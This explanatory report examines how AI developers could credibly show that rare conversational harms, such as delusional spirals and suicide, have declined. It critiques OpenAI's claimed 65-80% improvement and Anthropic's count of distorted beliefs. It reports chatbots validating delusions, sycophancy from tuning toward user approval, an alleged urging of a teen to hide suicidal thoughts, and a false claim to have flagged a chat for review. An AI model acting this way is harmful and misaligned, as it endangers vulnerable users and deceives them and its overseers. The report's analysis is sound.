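# How an AI developer could credibly show that rare conversational harms have declined

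## What a decline in rare harms means and why it is hard to measure

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT every week. A small share of them have at-risk conversations, in which the user shows signs of delusion, mania, suicidal thinking or harmful dependence on the chatbot. Since 2025, families, journalists and clinicians have described cases in which a chatbot's replies seem to have made such a user worse, and developers have responded that their newer models do this less often. Testing that claim calls for the methods of epidemiology and drug safety, because the harms are rare and mostly happen in private. Two cases from 2025 illustrate these harms.

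On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Within days, the replies had persuaded him that he had founded a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). He asked repeatedly whether he was losing his mind (one early reply was "Not even remotely crazy"), wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, barely ate, and peeked through his curtains for a van he expected to come for him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* puts the conversations at 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks also asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about his theory in a leading way, and it joined in the praise. Some days later he described the theory to Gemini in neutral terms, and it estimated the chance of his being right at close to 0%. After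 that, his conversations with ChatGPT ended. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). He told Michigan Public (2026) that the discovery brought on suicidal thoughts, and he is now in therapy.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript, which runs to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how, when Brooks tried to report all this, ChatGPT's replies stated that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. When Brooks then wrote to OpenAI himself, the support team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

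Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI that the chatbot became his closest confidant, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages and images for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that the company's systems never stopped a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

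Brooks is also suing, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists both suits among the ChatGPT product liability cases. In August 2026 the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### From the conversation to the outcome

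Both cases follow the same four steps: an at-risk conversation, the chatbot's reply, the reply's effect on the user, and the eventual outcome for the user, such as a psychotic episode, a hospital admission or a death. A developer has records of the conversation and the reply. It sees the effect only to the extent that the user writes about it, and it usually doesn't see the outcome. Raine's parents learned what he had been typing because they searched his devices after he died.

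A decline at one link may not lead to a decline at the next. The failure rate is the share of a chatbot's replies in at-risk conversations that fall short of a stated standard. If a new model cuts the failure rate by two thirds while the number of at-risk conversations triples, users receive the same number of bad replies as before. The developer can truthfully report a large improvement even though a psychiatrist who sees the affected patients would have no reason to notice one.

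How well a judgment of a reply predicts its effect depends a good deal on the standard used. A standard might require only that a reply to a suicidal user point to outside help. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Tuquero, 2025). Those replies would meet the standard, but Raine still died. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children online, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harmful engagement.

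Harm may also accumulate over a conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the chatbot validates a belief, the user restates it with more conviction, and the chatbot generates its next reply from text that includes the restatement. In the paper's 300 simulated conversations, one copy of an OpenAI model played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played the chatbot, and paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the simulation supports the mechanism in text but does not show how strong it is in people. If the loop is real, the harm comes more from a long run of replies than from any single one, so the average reply could improve while the longest conversations stayed about as bad. The Raine complaint cites a result consistent with this from OpenAI's own documentation,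 in which GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on a self-harm test made of single prompts but 73.5% when the test used conversations of several turns.

Outcomes depend on much besides the chatbot. Brooks got free with the help of a rival product, and a count of deaths would not include him. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues in its defence that Raine had shown risk factors for suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. This argument concerns the base rate, which is how often an outcome would occur among users if the chatbot had no effect. With so many users, some will become psychotic or die by suicide in any month regardless of the chatbot's replies. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom report seeing similar dynamics in their clinical practice, concede that causality is hard to infer from anecdotal reports.

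### Rates and what they divide by

Prevalence is the share of people or conversations that show a condition in a given period. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of a week's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a given time. Prevalence can fall even when incidence doesn't. If 100 users enter a delusional episode each week and each episode lasts four weeks, about 400 episodes are under way at any moment. If the episodes shorten to two weeks, prevalence halves, which is a real improvement, but just as many people fall ill each week.

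A harm rate is a count of harms divided by a denominator, such as the number of users, conversations, messages or patients. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users corresponds to 0.01% of messages, so the choice of denominator changes the reported rate sevenfold. A rate per message also falls when users send more messages about unrelated topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets. Any rate can fall while the number of people affected stays the same. If a chatbot's user base grows by half, the rate per user must drop by a third to keep that number constant.

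Some of the most detailed evidence has no usable denominator. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The logs are valuable for studying what happens during a delusional spiral, but all 19 people were included because they had reported harm, so the 15.5% can't be used to estimate how many ordinary users ever enter one.

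### Finding rare cases with an imperfect tool

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so developers rely on classifiers, which are automated systems that label a conversation as showing, for example, suicidal intent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. When true cases are very rare, a classifier can look excellent even though most of the conversations it flags are not true cases.

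Suppose that 0.07% of conversations are true cases, a rate borrowed from OpenAI's figure for users. A million conversations then include 700 true cases and 999,300 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall catches 630 of the true cases. If it correctly clears 99.9% of the harmless conversations, it still flags the other 999. Of the 1,629 conversations it flags, 630 are true cases, so its precision is about 39%.

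The false alarms waste reviewers' time and also distort any trend, because they are included in the count. In the table, only one factor changes at a time.

| Per million conversations | True cases | Caught | False alarms | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 700 | 630 | 999 | 1,629 | 39% |
| True cases halve | 350 | 315 | 1,000 | 1,315 | 24% |
| False-alarm rate halves, true cases unchanged | 700 | 630 | 500 | 1,130 | 56% |

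Halving the number of true cases reduces the flagged total by only 19%. Improving the classifier so that it clears 99.95% of harmless conversations reduces the total by 31%, even though users experience just as much harm as before. A developer that published only the flagged total would therefore report a larger decline when only the classifier had improved than when the true cases had halved.

Medical testing can have the same difficulty more severely. *The First Positive* considers a disease that affects one person in 250,000. A test that never flags a healthy person has a precision of 100%, but if it wrongly flags even one healthy person in 13,000, precision falls to 4.9%. Cutting the test's recall from 100% to 90% then lowers precision only slightly, to 4.5%. Recall still matters because missed cases are left out of the count. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get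 useful recall.

How many cases a classifier finds also depends on its cutoff. According to the complaint, 181 of Raine's 377 flagged messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%. A photograph he uploaded in the hours before his death, which any human reader would have seen as an emergency, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Moore and colleagues, who used a language model to label their logs, raised the cutoff for the most serious categories to gain precision, expecting to lose some recall. They then checked the model's labels against 560 of their own. The two sets agreed at 0.566, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human readers agreed with one another at 0.613 on a closely related scale, so they too sometimes disagreed about the labels.

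### When the count is zero, or nearly so

If a tester finds no failures in *n* independent conversations, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for any *n* above 30.

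The rule requires large samples. A thousand test conversations without a failure exclude only rates above 0.3%, which is more than four times the 0.07% in the example above. To show that a failure happens in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations without one. The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. With 90% recall, the upper limit rises to about 3.3/*n*, and if a classifier cannot detect the failure at all, a count of zero means nothing however large *n* is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking of any report of no adverse events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

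Small counts above zero are also hard to interpret. If a chatbot were linked to ten deaths in one year and five in the next, with the same number of users, the drop could be due to chance. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, 15 deaths would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

### Other reasons a count can fall

If a developer's count of some harm has halved, its chatbot may well have become safer, but it may also have fewer users or different ones. If distressed people leave, or many new customers arrive wanting help with homework, the share of at-risk conversations falls even if the replies in them are as bad as ever. Some of the people who leave will turn to another company's chatbot, so the first developer's figures will improve while the harm continues elsewhere. People can also use more than one chatbot at once, as Brooks did on the day his delusion ended, when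 he spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other.

Definitions also change. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies, the guides that define sensitive conversations and bad replies. It adds that later figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company does not describe in detail how it identified the problematic exchanges. Without that description, an outsider cannot tell whether a reported decline comes from a better model or a narrower definition. Replacing or retuning the classifier creates the same problem even when the definition does not change, as the last row of the table shows.

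Counts that depend on people coming forward can fall even if the harm doesn't, because people may stop reporting it. Press attention may fade, a complaint form may become harder to find, or users may conclude from answers like the one Brooks received that writing in is pointless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is.

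### What a full claim has to specify

"Our new model is safer for people in crisis" is compatible with all these explanations. A testable claim has to specify the harm, the denominator, the comparison period, the method of measurement and the cause of the change. The following example uses invented numbers. Among adult users who showed signs of psychosis, the share of replies that affirmed a delusion fell from 8% in the first quarter of one year to 3% in the first quarter of the next. Clinicians rated random samples from both periods under the same rules, without knowing which model had produced each reply. The share fell among users who had moved to the new model but not among similar users who stayed on the old one.

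That is still a claim about replies. To claim that fewer of its users become psychotic, a developer would need a rate per user, a way to find new episodes without relying on what people happen to type, and an estimate of the base rate. It would also have to show both that the chatbot had been contributing to the episodes and that the change of model, rather than a change in its users or their care, accounts for the drop.

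## OpenAI's claim of a 65 to 80 percent reduction

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced a 65 to 80% reduction in how often ChatGPT's replies fell short of the company's standard in conversations touching on mental health. It attributed the reduction to its 3 October update of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August. OpenAI gave no figures on psychotic episodes, hospital admissions or deaths, so the announcement can't show that fewer users came to harm, even if all its numbers are right.

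### The published figures

OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of at-risk conversation were. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the numbers at 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would overstate the total.

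The shares of all messages were 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs, unlike the one for users, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

None of these figures measures how many people the chatbot made worse. As Platformer pointed out, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and a product with 800 million users will have many users with such thoughts regardless of how it replies.

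OpenAI used three methods to assess the improvement in replies. It estimated the failure rate in production traffic. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. It ran automated tests in which a language model graded the chatbot's replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

| | Traffic: fall in failure rate | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies | Automated test: share of acceptable replies | Automated test: fall in failures |
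|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the scores and does not appear in the announcement. For example, if acceptable replies rise from 27% to 92%, failures fall from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. With the automated results in this form, all three methods measure the reduction in failures, but their estimates differ considerably. The clinicians found the largest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the automated test showed the smallest.

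### Why the three methods give different answers

One reason is that they use different baseline models. For its estimate from user traffic, OpenAI compared the October model with the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The announcement describes the baseline for the automated tests only as "the previous GPT‑5 model", but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement published the same day, identifies it as the 15 August version.

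GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o before the October update. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reported that it gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies. Suppose GPT-4o gave 100 bad replies in a set of conversations about psychosis or mania. The August GPT-5 would have given at most 75. The October model would give 61 according to the clinicians' ratings, which is at most 19% fewer than the August model, but about 26 according to the traffic estimate, which is 65% fewer. These numbers come from different conversations and perhaps different standards, so they needn't match exactly, but 19% and 65% are far apart.

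Disagreement among the clinicians may account for part of the gap. They reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77% of the time, and random rating mistakes make any improvement look smaller than it is. If every reply had a correct verdict and each clinician missed it 15% of the time, two clinicians would agree on about 75% of replies, which is within the range OpenAI observed. If the true share of bad replies then fell from 40% to 12%, a reduction of 70%, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 23%, a reduction of 46%. So the clinicians' lower figures are not enough by themselves to refute the traffic estimate. But some of the disagreement is probably about what a good reply to a person in crisis is, and in those cases there is no correct verdict.

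The clinicians' samples were also fairly small, and OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4o's replies were bad, which is needed to calculate the uncertainty in the results. If the 677 replies about psychosis and mania were split evenly between the two models and 40% of GPT-4o's were bad, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. If only 10% were bad, it would run from no reduction to about 64%.

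OpenAI describes the raters as independent, but they belonged to its Global Physician Network, whose members also wrote ideal replies and advised on the company's approach. Some of them may have rated a chatbot they had helped to train. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

The automated tests show the largest improvements but are the least reliable evidence of how much the models improved. OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran the August model on them retrospectively. A test of this kind favours any new model, even one that is no better overall. If two models each fail on 10% of conversations, but on different ones, then on a test made up entirely of the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 100%.

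The supplement also has scores for two self-harm tests that OpenAI used before this update. The August model already did much better on these, and failures fell by 47% and 44%. Neither pair of scores matches the 77% and 91% in the announcement, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. OpenAI warns that error rates on such deliberately hard tests are not representative of ordinary traffic.

That leaves the traffic estimate, which comes closest to what users experienced. Its main weakness is that OpenAI published so little about it. OpenAI gave no margin of error and no starting rate, so the 65% could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. It also reported no comparison group of similar users who stayed on the August model, and it made other changes around the same time, such as rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For suicide and self-harm,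 the company itself attributes the fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model."

All of the estimates also depend on a standard OpenAI wrote. The company uses the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. Better compliance is good evidence that the model learned what the taxonomies describe, but only data on the users could show whether compliant replies help people.

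### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

To find these conversations in the first place, OpenAI needs a classifier, and the classifier's mistakes enter both the prevalence figures and the traffic estimate. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with medical tests and use a standard formula to correct for it. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *m* the share that the classifier flags, *r* its recall, and *s* the share of harmless conversations that it correctly clears. The flagged share is made up of true cases caught and false alarms:

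*m* = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected prevalence:

*p* = (*m* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

The classifier in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and *s* at 99.9%, flagged 0.163% of all conversations, from which the formula recovers the true prevalence of 0.07%. When *s* improves to 99.95%, measured prevalence drops by 31%, to 0.113%, although true prevalence has not changed. The formula still gives 0.07% if the developer uses the new value of *s*. With the old value, it gives 0.014%, and the developer will report a 79% fall that never happened. Correcting with an outdated error rate can therefore produce a larger false decline than the 31% seen without any correction.

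Estimating the error rates accurately takes a lot of reading when cases are this rare. Reviewers would have to read about 380,000 harmless conversations to establish that the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, give or take a tenth of that. They could read fewer by sampling the flagged conversations to estimate precision, then calculating *p* as the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. But this still requires the recall, and in the example the 70 missed cases per million are among more than 998,000 unflagged conversations, roughly one in 14,000.

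OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It does not give its system's precision or recall, or say whether the 0.07% has been corrected for errors. If it is a raw count, a system that wrongly flagged 7 unaffected users in every 10,000 would produce that figure without finding a single true case. The true figure is surely above zero, since some users do have psychosis, but it could be well below 0.07%, or higher if the system misses many cases. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity.

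False alarms can also distort the failure rate. Suppose replies are bad in 20% of true cases and never in false alarms. At the example's initial precision of 39%, the measured failure rate is 7.7%. If the number of true cases then halves, for instance because distressed users leave for another chatbot, precision falls to 24% and the measured failure rate to 4.8%. The replies appear to have improved by 38%, but they are still bad in 20% of true cases.

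### What happens when the number of users grows

Growth in the number of users can offset a lower failure rate. The number of bad replies in a week is the number of users, times the share who are at risk, times the replies each at-risk user receives, times the failure rate. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave ChatGPT's user base as 1.2 billion, 50 percent more than the 800 million of a year earlier.

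If the failure rate fell by 65% and stayed there, and the at-risk share and the replies per person did not change, the weekly number of bad replies is 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 times what it was, a fall of about 48%. For emotional reliance, where the failure rate fell by 80%, the same calculation gives a fall of 70%. For psychosis and mania, where the clinicians found a 39% reduction in the failure rate, it gives a fall of only 8.5%, which would be very hard to notice from outside the company.

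The result depends heavily on the assumption that the at-risk share stayed constant. A 90% rise in that share, from 0.07% to 0.133% of users, would have cancelled the entire 65% improvement. A smaller share would have made the fall in bad replies larger. Either is possible, because people's reasons for using ChatGPT can change a lot in a year.

### How far the claim can be trusted

There is a good case that the replies improved, because the three methods have different weaknesses. A shift in who uses ChatGPT could lower the failure rate in real conversations, but it can't affect a test in which both models answer the same conversations. A test that OpenAI built from old failures exaggerates progress, but this doesn't explain why the rate also fell in real conversations. If a language model grades too generously, that doesn't affect the grades psychiatrists give. Without a real improvement,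 each method would need a separate error in the same direction to produce these results.

OpenAI was also fairly open about the limits of its numbers. It disclosed how often its experts disagreed, explained why rare cases are hard to count, and warned that its hard tests do not represent typical use. Outside researchers, including some at Stanford and MIT, tested GPT-5 that autumn and also found it safer than its predecessor.

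Adler was not satisfied. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In a New York Times essay that ran elsewhere as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler replied that if OpenAI believed this, "it should prove it". He called the release of the prevalence figures a small step, and objected that the company had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish for other kinds of safety data. (OpenAI gave up the plan for erotica in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), investors and staff had worried about safety, and the system for estimating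 users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time.)

Adler's objection is right about prevalence but too strong about replies. OpenAI compared the October model's replies with those of earlier models, but it published no earlier figure for the share of users in distress. The announcement therefore shows that replies to people with signs of psychosis improved, but not whether there were more or fewer such people than before.

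In a Georgetown Law critique, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies focus mostly on what OpenAI left undisclosed. They pointed to missing detail on how the company identified problematic exchanges, and asked why it had chosen these categories and not, for example, substance abuse. They also asked how independent the clinicians were, and whether they could change anything if their advice conflicted with making money. OpenAI had not committed to updating its figures on a regular schedule, they noted, and they argued that occasional blog posts with metrics the company picks itself can't replace measurements over time that let the public see whether harms are declining.

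This last point is the hardest one for OpenAI to answer, given its own warning about comparability.

A developer has good reasons to refine its definitions as it learns more. To keep later rates comparable with earlier ones, it would need to either keep using the old definitions alongside the new ones for a while or apply the new ones to stored conversations from the earlier period.

### Whether an earlier baseline exists

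August 2025 is an awkward baseline because the worst known period came before it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs that period from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

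That April its engineers were choosing between candidate updates to GPT-4o. In a trial on some of ChatGPT's users, people preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and within two days the company decided to withdraw it. Its engineers concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked.

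OpenAI had no test for this tendency, known as sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Adler writes in DT Next that checking for it costs less than $10 in computing power. The withdrawal did not end the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, as the default, and Altman counted GG among the overly sycophantic versions too. Brooks's three weeks of delusion began nine days after OpenAI decided to restore GG.

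Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the 0.07% comes from a statistical sample of conversations that OpenAI's safety team analysed after GPT-5's release in August. There is no comparable public figure for the spring. The clinicians' comparison uses an earlier baseline, GPT-4o, but the announcement does not specify which version of GPT-4o they used, and HH, GG and the versions before them behaved differently from one another.

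The improvement may well be larger than 65% if measured from the spring of 2025, since GPT-5 had already removed some of the problem by August. It may be smaller if measured from late 2024, before the sycophantic updates, because part of the progress would be undoing their effects.

OpenAI might still be able to build an earlier baseline. Adler found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the Brooks transcript from May 2025, so such tools can detect problems in conversations from that time. If OpenAI has kept a random sample from those months, it could apply its current classifier and standard to both the old conversations and the new ones. Users will have deleted some of the old ones, perhaps the most embarrassing or painful, and the company would have to estimate how much that skews the result.

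If the sample no longer exists, OpenAI could have the old model answer a fixed set of conversations again. This would give a failure rate but not the prevalence, and would miss the feedback between user and chatbot in long conversations.

### The claim since October 2025

OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT after the October update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. By late November, customers could choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality. The 65 to 80% figure therefore covers one model over a few weeks, and later models need to be measured separately.

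In November 2025, with the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI made its tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release safety checks. Results can be compared from one model to the next as long as the tests stay the same, but OpenAI had cautioned in October that the new tests might change. The scores come from hard test conversations, so they don't measure how often real users get a bad reply.

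OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported progress on cases in which danger becomes clear only gradually. The update gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes that carry earlier warning signs from one conversation to another. In long single conversations, safe responses "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

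OpenAI gave no starting scores, and without them the percentages could mean very different things. A rise from 20% safe responses to 30% is an improvement of 50%, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%. But failures fall by 12.5% in the first case (from 80% to 70%) and by 75% in the second (from 40% to 10%).

The figure limits how good the earlier results can have been. No score can exceed 100%, so a score that rose by half must have started at 67% or lower. Before the update, ChatGPT must therefore have failed in at least a third of these test conversations about suicide and self-harm. (If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it failed in at least half.) Yet in October 2025 the company had reported over 95% reliability on another set of challenging long conversations. These results can both be true, because the May tests used requests that look harmless without the earlier conversation, but the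 95% did not mean that long conversations were largely a solved problem.

When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced new evaluations for users under 18, on subjects including self-harm and eating disorders, and promised to "measure and publish what we are learning". The first report followed on 7 October. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on a Reuters story, reported that the user paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations in which a break reminder appeared.

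These facts describe use and are only loosely related to harm. An average is a poor way to find rare cases. Brooks spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, but one user like him in a thousand would raise the daily average by less than a minute. The figure on break reminders has no comparison group, and many chats end within any given five minutes even without a reminder. To measure the reminders' effect, OpenAI would have to withhold them from a random group of similar users and count how many stopped anyway. On the same day, outside testers reported that the teen version's alerts to parents often failed, which OpenAI disputed.

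Human reviewers can't fill the gap on their own. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. When a team has more cases than it can read, the number it reads depends on its staffing. The count of reviewed cases could stay level even if the problem doubled, or fall because reviewers left.

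In October 2025 Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months or a year, showing whether its changes had made the harms it was tracking less common. OpenAI does not appear to have done so. Its announcements of May and August 2026 contain no prevalence figures, and the reported findings on teenagers are about time spent and breaks taken. The 0.07% and the two figures of 0.15% remain single measurements from the autumn of 2025. Outsiders cannot tell from what OpenAI has published whether the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis has changed since then, though it may have halved or doubled.

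## Anthropic's count of distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how often conversations with its chatbot, Claude, could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Outsiders can examine this count more closely than OpenAI's because Anthropic included full definitions, the instructions given to the classifiers and the results of checking the classifiers. The researchers found the most serious kind of distorted belief in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations, such problems had become more common over the previous year.

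### How the count worked

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They analyzed the sample with Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk, and no one read the conversations themselves. In Clio, Claude answers set questions about each conversation, groups similar answers and describes each group. Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the descriptions for identifying details before a person sees them. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that personal information could still get through if several safeguards failed together.

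A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help. That left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The scale for distorted beliefs is called reality distortion potential. In a mild case, Claude might let a small factual error pass. In a moderate case it validates a questionable belief, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The rating also depends on what is at stake, how often the problem recurs and whether the user pushes back. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play.

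One group of severe conversations resembles the cases that worry clinicians. Users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude called this "CONFIRMED" or a "SMOKING GUN". But the severe category is wider than psychosis. One example in the classifier's instructions is a user who wants to invest his life savings because he thinks the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin.

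Anthropic's 0.076% is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, although the numbers are close. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed such signs, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude's replies made things worse or could have.

The 0.076% figure is a share of all conversations, not only at-risk ones, so it isn't a failure rate and would fall if more people arrived with code to fix. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and almost none of those showed distortion. If those conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the total would grow by 40% and the figure would drop to about 0.054%, but just as many users would be misled.

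### Potential and actualized distortion

A transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Where that potential was moderate or severe, they also used Opus 4.5 to check for signs that the distortion had taken hold, which they call actualized distortion. For beliefs, the sign might be that a user adopts a conspiracy theory and ends a relationship over it. For actions, the user has to regret something and blame Claude's influence. One user wrote "you made me do stupid things" after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

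| | Share of conversations | About one in | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,300 | 0.072–0.080% |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | 2,100 | 0.045–0.052% |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | 5,600 | 0.016–0.021% |

The paper gives the second and third intervals as numbers. It shows the first only as error bars on a chart, so that interval is calculated here from the sample size.

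About 720 conversations had actualized reality distortion and 7,200 had moderate or severe potential for it, a ratio of about one in ten. Dividing the actualized rate (0.048%) by the rate of severe potential (0.076%) gives almost two thirds, but that isn't the share of severe cases that were actualized, because the actualized cases include moderate ones.

Sharma and colleagues think the actualized rates are probably too low. Users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and those who still hold the false belief see no reason for regret. Most users with actualized reality distortion were still convinced when the conversation ended, and the study has no information on what happened to them afterwards.

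### How far the labels can be trusted

To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and these 350 ratings were compared with Opus 4.5's. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because two raters choosing at random among four levels would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

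More importantly, a rating that is off by one level counts as agreement within one level, but it can still change the result. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, moderate reality distortion potential occurred in about one conversation in 245, so moderate cases outnumber severe ones by more than five to one. If Opus 4.5 rated even one moderate case in 20 as severe, those mistakes would make up over a quarter of the reported severe cases.

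Other errors make the count too low. When the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 11.7% of those in which the larger one found moderate or severe potential. The researchers checked the actualized labels less thoroughly. They adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of examples, and argued that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many false alarms in the larger set they had searched. That argument is fair, but it doesn't give an error rate.

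Using Claude to grade Claude also carries some risk. Opus 4.5, the grader, had written the replies in roughly an eighth of the conversations, and related models had written the rest. If these models all tend to rate flattering replies as reasonable, the grader will miss some of the same problems as the chatbot.

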